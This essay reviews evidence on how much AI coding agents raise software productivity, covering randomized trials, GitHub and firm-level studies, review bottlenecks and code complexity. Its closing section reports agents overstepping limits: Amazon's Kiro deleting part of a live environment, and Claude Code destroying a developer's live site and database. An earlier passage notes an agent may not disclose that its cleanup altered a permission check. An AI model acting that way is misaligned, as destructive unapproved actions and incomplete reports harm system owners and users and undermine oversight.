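The rule assumes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For an eightfold increase in code, Kwa's estimate varies only between 2.75 and 2.91 as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, a programmer would spend less of her day coding as AI made it faster. She would then produce eight times as much code only if her coding were more than eight times as fast, and she could put the time she saved into other work. If code is a good substitute, she would spend more of her day coding, so a smaller speedup would be enough.

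The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is worth as much per line as the old. In METR's first trial, the ten developers with tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, which is Kwa's central figure, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, which distinguishes routine from important code, then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times.

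Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistical methods for a single check. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree. The method also assumes that researchers divide their time rationally, but Kwa admits that they may write more code partly because it has become fun.

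### Trials of agents in 2026

Agents have changed greatly since METR's second trial began, but the randomized studies of 2026 address narrower questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student to work with either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

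The students with the agent finished sooner, and their programs met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did little better at this than the others, although they had started with better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at adding features.

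A trial that times only the first task would therefore miss any extra time someone later spends changing the agent's code by hand. An engineer who can also use an agent for the later change may lose less time. Students working on a small game are also very different from professionals who maintain a product for years.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, nobody could switch to work that suited the model better. The pilot shows how much a better model can help on one easily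 scored task, but not how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

The largest of these trials studied social scientists, many of whom write code to analyse data. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents two months of access to Claude Code. They became more likely than a control group to use AI to clean data (34% against 25%) and to check whether their results held up under different methods (39% against 28%).

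Over six months, they started 14% more projects based on data but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. But Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern at software firms, where gains in coding led to smaller gains in finished output.

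## Whether firms ship more software

An engineer who finishes her tasks sooner doesn't necessarily help her company release more software. Most companies require a second person to approve code before it is released, so the extra code she writes may only lengthen that person's queue.

### Faster authors, the same reviewers

Suppose five engineers each submit two pull requests a day, and one senior colleague reviews all ten. Each review takes 24 minutes, so the ten fill the four hours a day the reviewer has. The engineers then start using agents and submit three a day each. Reviewing all 15 would take six hours, so the reviewer still gets through ten, and the other five join a queue. Each engineer submits 50% more, but the company releases no more than before. If each pull request written with agents takes 30 minutes to review instead of 24, the reviewer gets through only eight a day, and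 the company releases less than before.

This is a review bottleneck. People and agents write code faster than anyone can review it, so review limits what the company ships. The break-even condition leaves out this effect if C covers only the author's own checking. In the date filter example, an engineer who needed 20 minutes to fix the model's draft still saved 14 minutes. If a colleague then needs 15 minutes longer to review that code than code she wrote herself, the company loses a minute, even though delegating the task was the right choice from her point of view.

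*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes something similar at Assembled, the software company Wang co-founded. After adopting agents, its engineers kept saying they felt much faster, but the company was merging only slightly more pull requests. The median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and some engineers had dozens of pull requests waiting. In an interview for Chen and Stratton's study, a junior engineer described a project where the one senior engineer who could approve changes looked at the junior's work about once a week. The anecdote appears in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated.

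### How much of the extra code becomes a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that users install. It matched each developer who took up autocomplete in 2022 or agents in 2025 with one who had been about as active exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

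The table shows the increase in weeks 21 to 30. Interactive agents work while the developer watches and directs them, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a pull request.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
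| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported | About 30% |

The best-known result, that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, comes from the last column. The 180% includes commits made by autonomous agents, but the 30% has no separate entry for them because they can't publish releases. Excluding the agents lowers the increase in commits to 145% and leaves the 30% unchanged. However, developers who used autonomous agents are also in the interactive group, so that group's 20% increase in releases may include some releases of code the agents wrote. The 30% is therefore best compared with an increase in commits of between 145% and 180%.

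Pass-through is the share of a gain in code written that appears as a gain in finished software. For interactive agents, it is 20/109, or about 19%, when code is measured in commits, but only 3% when it is measured in lines. Agents are known for writing long-winded code, so measuring in lines probably overstates the loss. For autocomplete, pass-through from commits to releases is 28%.

These percentages average each developer's own change, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a full-time one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Weighting each quarter by its previous number of commits reduces the overall gain from 109% to about 70%, which is closer to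 what a company would notice.

The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. If these developers were also the more active ones, they would have gained less at every stage, which could explain part of the drop between commits and releases. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar drop at every level of activity.

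They also checked whether people adopt tools when they are about to get busy. Developers who took up Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were making 23% more commits by the end of the period. Even if that whole increase came from developers being busier rather than from Docker, most of the 109% increase would remain.

The effect on releases differed greatly between tools. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimated effect was 1% for GitHub's interactive agent and close to zero for OpenAI's Codex. The 95% interval for GitHub's agent runs from about −15% to 17%, so the agent could still have helped. Different people chose each tool, which may explain some of the difference. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so better models probably raised output too.

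### New apps and their users

If developers are releasing more software, app stores should get more new apps. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google's Android store had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

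People didn't use the larger batches of new apps any more than the earlier, smaller ones. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed flat for iPhone and Android apps and fell for Chrome extensions, which had already been in decline. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

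Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps didn't even help people find something that suited them better, which seems too strong. The number of new apps with some users probably grew, from at most 10,500 a month (21% of up to 50,000) to 14,000 (14% of 100,000). Someone who switches to a better app doesn't necessarily use apps more, and good new apps may take longer than three months to become known. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell directly to other companies, such as the invoice application.

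### Where the extra code gets held up

Chen and Stratton studied companies instead of individuals. The August 2026 version of their paper uses 300 million records, including code, calendars and work items, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

| Measure | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
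| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Even a 12% rise would be 40% of the gain in lines of code, or about half of the gain in pull requests. Firms also didn't complete significantly more whole projects, and employment didn't detectably change.

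Issues don't appear to have become larger after firms adopted AI. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction didn't change after adoption.

The researchers attribute the gap to review. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled. According to Pipeline Mag, pull requests didn't get any bigger. The increase in revisions suggests that the drafts had more faults, because overloaded reviewers would take longer but would have no obvious reason to send more changes back. Revisions may also have increased because some firms tightened their approval rules after outages.

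In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes how fast people produce drafts and how good the drafts are, so it can create a review bottleneck. Based on the reported figures, if firms submit 23% more pull requests and each takes 49% more of a reviewer's time, total reviewing work rises by 83% (1.23 × 1.49). With the same reviewing hours, firms would finish a third fewer pull requests. Resolved issues didn't fall, so either reviewers put in more hours or much of the extra 49% was waiting time.

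Other data suggest that larger changes add to the problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and review took 91% longer. Their organisations didn't release software more often or more quickly.

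### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 by 802 developers at the software company that had asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company came close to its target ten months after setting it.

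AI may not explain all of this increase. In the strictest comparison, which removes anything that affected all developers in the same month, AI users were submitting 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain was associated with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But busy developers also use AI more, so this comparison doesn't show how much light users would gain by using it more. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and AI may have contributed to that too, for example through automated reviewers. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.1.

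The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests included more new features and bug fixes. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers in large, old projects.

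Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, which would pay for roughly ten minutes of an experienced engineer's time at $2 a minute.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

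| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before, but nine times as many changes went through without any human review. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the table doesn't show how closely reviewers looked at the code. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to approve probably has less time for each, and a junior developer learns less from an approval than from an explanation.

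The faults the company could easily count didn't become more common. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although the number per developer rose because there were more pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same codebase. These are crude measures, since people undo only changes they recognise as bad. He and colleagues also had no data on outages or on how hard the new code was to maintain.

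### Why the results differ

All three studies found more pull requests, and their estimates differ largely because they define adoption differently.

| Study population | What counts as adoption | Rise in pull requests | Rise in finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub developers | One developer starts using an interactive agent | 65% | 20% more releases |
| 718 firms | The firm adopts agents | 23% | At most 12% more resolved issues |
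| One company | One employee uses AI, at April 2026 levels | 46% | Not measured |

When a firm adopts agents, some of its engineers may hardly use them. Suppose half the engineers use the tool and submit 46% more pull requests, as at He's company, while the other half submit as many as before. The firm's total then rises by 23%, which matches Chen and Stratton's figure. Similarly, if finished work rises by at most 12% across the whole firm, it could rise by up to 24% among the half who use the tool, which would be consistent with the 20% rise in releases on GitHub.

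The owner of a public project can publish a release whenever they like, but an engineer at a firm usually needs a colleague's approval to finish a piece of work. A release is also a looser measure, since it can contain one small fix or a year's work.

Selection also affects the results. The GitHub developers chose to adopt the tools and may have been especially keen on them. He and colleagues consider their company close to a best case, because it had many new codebases, no limits on AI spending and a public target. The other 718 firms are therefore a better guide to the usual outcome.

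The company in He's study also merged far more code, but the researchers had no records from its issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether it finished more work. It might have shipped twice as many useful features, or its finished work might have grown less than its code, as at the other firms.

Timing also matters because the company's output grew most in early 2026, just as Chen and Stratton's data ended. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that they have since extended the study to August 2026, with 445 million records from 655 firms. Woodruff had argued days earlier that developers were producing code faster than they could read it, and thought the November version supported this.

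### When more code stops helping

To explain why gains shrink on the way to a release, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a series of stages. People turn lines into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as designing, checking and coordinating. If one stage produces A times as much as before and the work available at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

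[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly output responds to a small increase in what the previous stage supplies, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is large, plenty of code can make up for a lack of reviewing, but when σ is close to zero, whichever is scarcer limits output.

The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, and they make ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28, so the predicted factor for files is (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.54. Putting 1.54 into the formula gives the prediction for commits, and so on. The next table compares the predicted increases with the measured ones.

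| Stage | Autocomplete, predicted | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, predicted | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% | 20% |

According to the formula, a tool that only writes lines of code would raise releases by less than 10%, even if it wrote unlimited code. Autocomplete had nearly reached that limit in 2022. Agents did better than predicted at every stage, presumably because they also help with later work, such as combining changes across files and preparing pull requests. In this model, help at later stages raises releases more. A 30% increase in pull requests leads to 13% more releases, which is more than any amount of extra code could achieve.

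Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have measured how software production works. The 0.25 comes entirely from autocomplete and depends on the assumption that developers don't move the time they save into reviewing or other later work. If they do, the formula gives the wrong value for how well code and later work substitute for each other.

### Why eightfold code need not mean eightfold research

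Kwa's model of Anthropic does let people move their time. As described earlier, it turns eight times as much merged code into about 2.8 times as much research output if researchers used to spend half their time coding, or about twice as much after an allowance for wordier code. The 2.8 comes from assuming an elasticity of exactly 1. Kwa also works out what other values would imply. If coding becomes g times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, their output grows by a factor of

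U = [0.5g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code they write grows by a factor of g^σ × U^(1−σ). This second factor has to equal eight.

With an elasticity of zero, that is impossible, because coding and other work would be strict complements, meaning that more of one would be useless without more of the other. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, and each hour of other work needs an hour's worth of code. If coding became instant, she could spend all eight hours on the other work and do twice as much of it. Her research output and the code she could use would at most double, however much code the tool could write. In the Demirer model, strict complements would mean no gain, because the people doing the later work couldn't get any extra time.

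The more easily code makes up for other work, the less coding has to speed up to reach the eightfold increase.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup in coding needed | Share of time then spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time. If so, the elasticity is at least 0.5. Data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would give a better estimate.

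This lower bound is compatible with the 0.25 from GitHub because the two numbers describe different inputs. In the GitHub model, σ measures how easily more lines of code can replace the work of turning those lines into a finished change. They mostly can't, because a longer draft still has to be checked. Kwa's σ measures how easily more finished code can replace other research work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. More substitution is possible here, because a researcher who can quickly program five versions of an experiment may not need to spend a day deciding which one to run. Anthropic also counts only merged code, which has already passed whatever checks the company requires.

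Kwa's bound would also be less firm if some of the extra code were padding. With an elasticity of 0.25, an eightfold increase would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up only 1.5% of researchers' time. Kwa's figure after allowing for wordiness is a 4.4-fold increase in useful code. That would require coding to be about 31 times as fast and to take up 7% of their time, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times, even though AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began and the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

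The gain also shrinks if AI helps less with important code than with routine code. When Kwa assumes this, the eightfold increase gives 2.3 to 2.7 times as much research output, before adjusting for wordiness. But in the model, AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

When AI researchers become more productive, their company's overall progress speeds up by less than their output does, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, 2.8 times the output makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and twice the output about 1.5 times as fast. These estimates would be consistent with Anthropic's statement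 in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two.

### Whether automated review removes the bottleneck

If human review limits what a company ships, an AI reviewer could in principle increase its output more than a faster coding agent would. Assembled built one that approves low-risk pull requests, and Wang calls the early results very promising. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, switched on an AI reviewer for 18 of its engineers, and they more than doubled their pull requests. But the company says they weren't writing more code, so they must have split it into smaller pull requests. These may be easier to review and safer to release, but the higher count doesn't mean the engineers produced twice as much software.

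An automated reviewer removes the review bottleneck if it finds the faults that people would have found, or if it lets through only changes that people didn't need to read. If it approves faulty code, it only postpones the work, because someone will have to deal with the faults after release. The review queue gets shorter in either case, so firms can't tell from waiting times or merge counts which has happened.

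For some changes, dropping human review makes sense even if the automated reviewer misses faults. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check a change and finds a fault in one out of 50. The company then spends 500 minutes on review for every fault found. That is too long if the changes are new version numbers and a typical fault takes an hour to fix later, but well worth it if they affect who can see a customer's invoices. Whether dropping review helps therefore depends on how well the company can tell low-risk changes from others, and an agent may not report that its cleanup also changed the permission check.

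He's company greatly expanded automated review without a visible rise in undone changes, which is mildly encouraging. *Agentic Code Review* cites a less encouraging report from Faros, in which the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request more than tripled, but it warns that Faros sells products in this market. The figures also don't show whether the unreviewed changes caused the incidents. Anthropic's reviewing agent would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents.

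A company could check its automatically approved changes by sending a random sample to experienced reviewers, without telling them that the changes had already passed. If they found no serious fault in 300 changes, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contained a serious fault that such reviewers would notice. The company in He's study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the study, so 300 would be about 4% of a month's work. The check would still miss faults that neither AI nor people can see by reading the code, such as a design that makes later changes harder.

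## What faults that nobody fixes cost later

The break-even condition counts only the faults that someone finds before release. If a fault gets past the engineer, her colleague and any automated reviewer, whoever deals with it months later is unlikely to charge the time to the task that caused it. To include this cost, let m be the extra chance of a missed fault when the model writes the code instead of the engineer, and let L be what a missed fault costs, in minutes. Delegating then saves time if

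W + I + C + F + mL < H

### How rare a missed fault has to be

When fixing took 20 minutes, delegating the date filter to the model saved the engineer 14 minutes. If a missed fault takes ten hours (600 minutes) to deal with, delegating loses time on average once m, the rate of extra missed faults per task, exceeds 14/600. That is about 2.3%, or one extra missed fault in 43 tasks.

| Cost of a missed fault (L) | Highest m at which the model still saves time |
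|---|---|
| 1 hour | 23% |
| 10 hours | 2.3% |
| 100 hours | 0.23% |

If a date filter leaves out the last day of the month, a customer complains and the engineer might spend an hour correcting it. An export that shows one customer's invoices to another could easily take up 100 hours. The engineer might therefore reasonably delegate the filter but write the export's permission check herself, even if the model is equally good at both.

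People miss faults in their own code too, so m can be zero or negative. When the alternative is a junior, m compares the model's code with the junior's after the engineer's review. When the model's code needed 20 minutes of fixing, the model took one minute more of the engineer's time than the junior did. If the model's code contained an undetected ten-hour fault in one fewer task per hundred than the junior's, that would save an average of six minutes a task, putting the model five minutes ahead.

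She can hardly learn m from experience. Suppose 2% of her own tasks hide a fault and 4.3% of the model's do. She would need about 900 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and she would have to trace every later failure back to its task. At four tasks a day, that would take nearly two years, and the model would be long out of date by then. A large company can collect enough tasks, but its measures still cover only faults that someone noticed. This limit applies to the share of changes that were later undone, which stayed flat at the company that doubled its pull requests.

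### Code that works but is too complicated

Code that never fails can also create extra work later. Technical debt is future work created by code that functions now but is hard to understand or change, and people do that work a little at a time. If the model's filter saves 14 minutes today but adds two minutes to every later change to the same code, the saving is gone after seven changes.

In 2026, a programmer had a leading model write a change of just over 200 lines. The change mostly followed the pattern of existing code, which is the kind of job models do well. One 24-line function made user-supplied text safe to put in an HTTP header, the information a web server sends ahead of a page. The programmer confirmed that the approach was right, saw that the tests covered all the edge cases, and accepted the code.

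The project's automatic checks then failed because they required the tests to run every statement, and one had never run. That statement was meant to put a zero in front of short character codes, but an earlier step had already removed every character with a code that short, so no test could have reached it. The programmer rewrote the function using a library's existing encoder. This shortened the function by 15 lines, around 8% of the whole change.

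The 8% is a minimum for this change, since the programmer didn't rewrite the other 180 or so lines. It is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because the function attracted attention only by failing a check. The shorter version also encodes some characters unnecessarily, so it isn't better in every way. Nothing else depended on the function's inner workings, so anyone could have replaced it later without changing the rest of the program.

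Still, the programmer had read the code and was about to merge it. In the break-even condition, the code would have counted as a first-try success with no fix cost.

### Whether the excess builds up

If every change is 8% longer than it needs to be, the codebase ends up 8% too long, which a team might never notice. But if each round has to work around the earlier excess and adds another 8%, the code is about 2.2 times as long as necessary after ten rounds (1.08¹⁰).

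People who expect complexity to accumulate worry especially about hidden coupling, where two pieces of code have to change together but the program still compiles if someone changes only one. In the invoice application, the list and the export might each contain a copy of the permission rule. An agent that updates the rule for the list may miss the other copy, and agents can create such copies faster than people or other agents can track them.

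Others expect better models to clean up the code cheaply. Models are already good at restructuring code, and teams may not ask for it often enough because it takes time and tokens. If an agent can rewrite the invoice pages from scratch in an afternoon, old mistakes don't have to pile up. Some programmers add that duplicated code matters less if agents make all the changes, since an agent can easily make the same correction in six places.

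Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. It expects Claude's code to be better than human-written code within a year. These are the opinions of people at the company that sells the model, and not all of them agree. Rewriting code can also introduce faults that people miss. At Itaú, the agents' code broke undocumented rules in an older system, and an agent that rewrites such a system could lose those rules altogether.

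### Projects before and after adopting AI

Two studies of open-source projects tested whether code becomes more complex after developers adopt AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 projects that began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Cursor gained its agent during this period, so the study covers a mix of chat, editing across several files and early agents.

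*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used much the same design for projects with at least ten pull requests from agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Most of these projects received their first agent pull request in the spring or early summer of 2025. Agents were the first visible AI tool in 401 of the projects, while another 117 had already used an AI code editor.

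Both studies analyzed the code with SonarQube, which examines code without running it. It counts warnings about possible problems and scores complexity by how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, not significant | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%, not significant |
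| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose in all three groups, whether or not the projects sped up. Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. That gain faded after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Part of the increase comes from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for how quickly each codebase was growing, the extra warnings disappeared, but about 9% extra complexity remained. Cursor users therefore seem to have produced about as many warnings as other developers writing as much code, but their code was somewhat more complex.

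The added complexity probably explains only a little of why Cursor's speed gain faded. By the study's estimates, complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel the gain, and a 42% rise would reduce the lines added by only about a fifth. The researchers suspect that many developers got frustrated and used Cursor less. The gain persisted in months when someone edited the project's Cursor settings, but someone was also actively working on the project in those months.

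In projects where agents were the first AI tool, by contrast, developers were still adding more lines than expected six months later. The results for projects that already had an AI editor are less certain, because Agarwal and colleagues had only 73 projects to compare them with. Complexity was also already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the 43%.

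Neither study measured how long later changes took. The complexity score was designed for code that people read, and the Cursor researchers doubt whether it suits code that agents write and maintain.

### Agents that have to live with their own code

A benchmark can test this more directly by making agents build on their own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Over the next four steps, it has to add two more programming languages, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and then three further languages. At each step, the agent starts a new session with only the new instructions and its existing code. If it wrote the first version for Python alone, it has to rewrite much of the program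 at the second step and again at the fifth.

The tests are strict, since a step counts as solved only if everything from the earlier steps still works. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the steps, and no model completed a whole problem. On average, the last step cost 2.2 times as much as the first, though some of the increase may be because the programs had grown.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated, which they call erosion. They give each function a weight of

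paths × √lines

where "paths" is the number of independent routes through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and ten small functions with two paths and 16 lines each, which weigh 8 apiece. Its erosion is 160/240, or 67%. That is about the average for the agents' programs. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known wasteful pattern.

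| | All models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, told to avoid sloppy code | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 68% | 49% | 21% | 34% |
| Verbosity | 44% | 32% | 21% | 19% |
| Steps solved | 2–15% | 14.8% | 9.2% | – |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the open-source projects' histories, and it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs. Some of that difference in speed is unsurprising, because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may barely affect a project with a million lines.

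These results partly support both forecasts. When given a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average open-source project and cost about 11% more. But it solved fewer steps, and for most models the prompt only made the code start out better. The code still got worse with each step. Newer models didn't always write cleaner code. Erosion fell from 73% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7.

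Optimists recommend giving an agent a separate turn just to tidy its code, but the researchers never tried this. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

### When a stranger changes the code

The best evidence that code written with AI is no harder to maintain comes from a controlled experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application. About half used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

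Developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The two groups' finished code also scored almost the same for quality. Using an AI assistant in the first phase had cut the median time by about 31%, so on these numbers it saved the first developer time without detectably slowing the second.

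The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, though. The results are still consistent with a slowdown of 38 minutes, about a fifth of the median time for the other code. The developers also made only one change to a small application, so complexity had little chance to build up.

Borg and colleagues gave every solution to someone who had never seen it, which isolates the effect of the code itself but leaves out what the original author knows. When Balepur and colleagues had students extend their own programs, those who had used an agent did worse than others whose first programs were equally good. An engineer who expects to maintain the invoice export herself may therefore lose more by delegating it than one who will hand it to another team.

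### Failures in live systems

Companies seldom publish the full cause of an outage, so much of the public evidence on AI's role comes from leaked documents and denials. Amazon is the best-documented case. The newsletter Tech Brew (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon replied that the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It blamed "user error" in setting access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both explanations may be true, because an agent can delete part of a live system only if someone has given it access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to the live systems that customers use.

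In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, much like Bob in Glyph's example.

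Accounts of what Amazon then required also differ. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which Amazon denies. The broadcaster NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reported that the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

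A rule that requires two reviews only for AI-assisted changes makes delegating to a model take longer, so it is harder for delegation to break even. If every change needs two reviews, whoever wrote it, all the options take longer and the comparison between them barely changes.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a smaller failure that involved no large company. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when he realised that his live site was being destroyed, including a database with years of course material.

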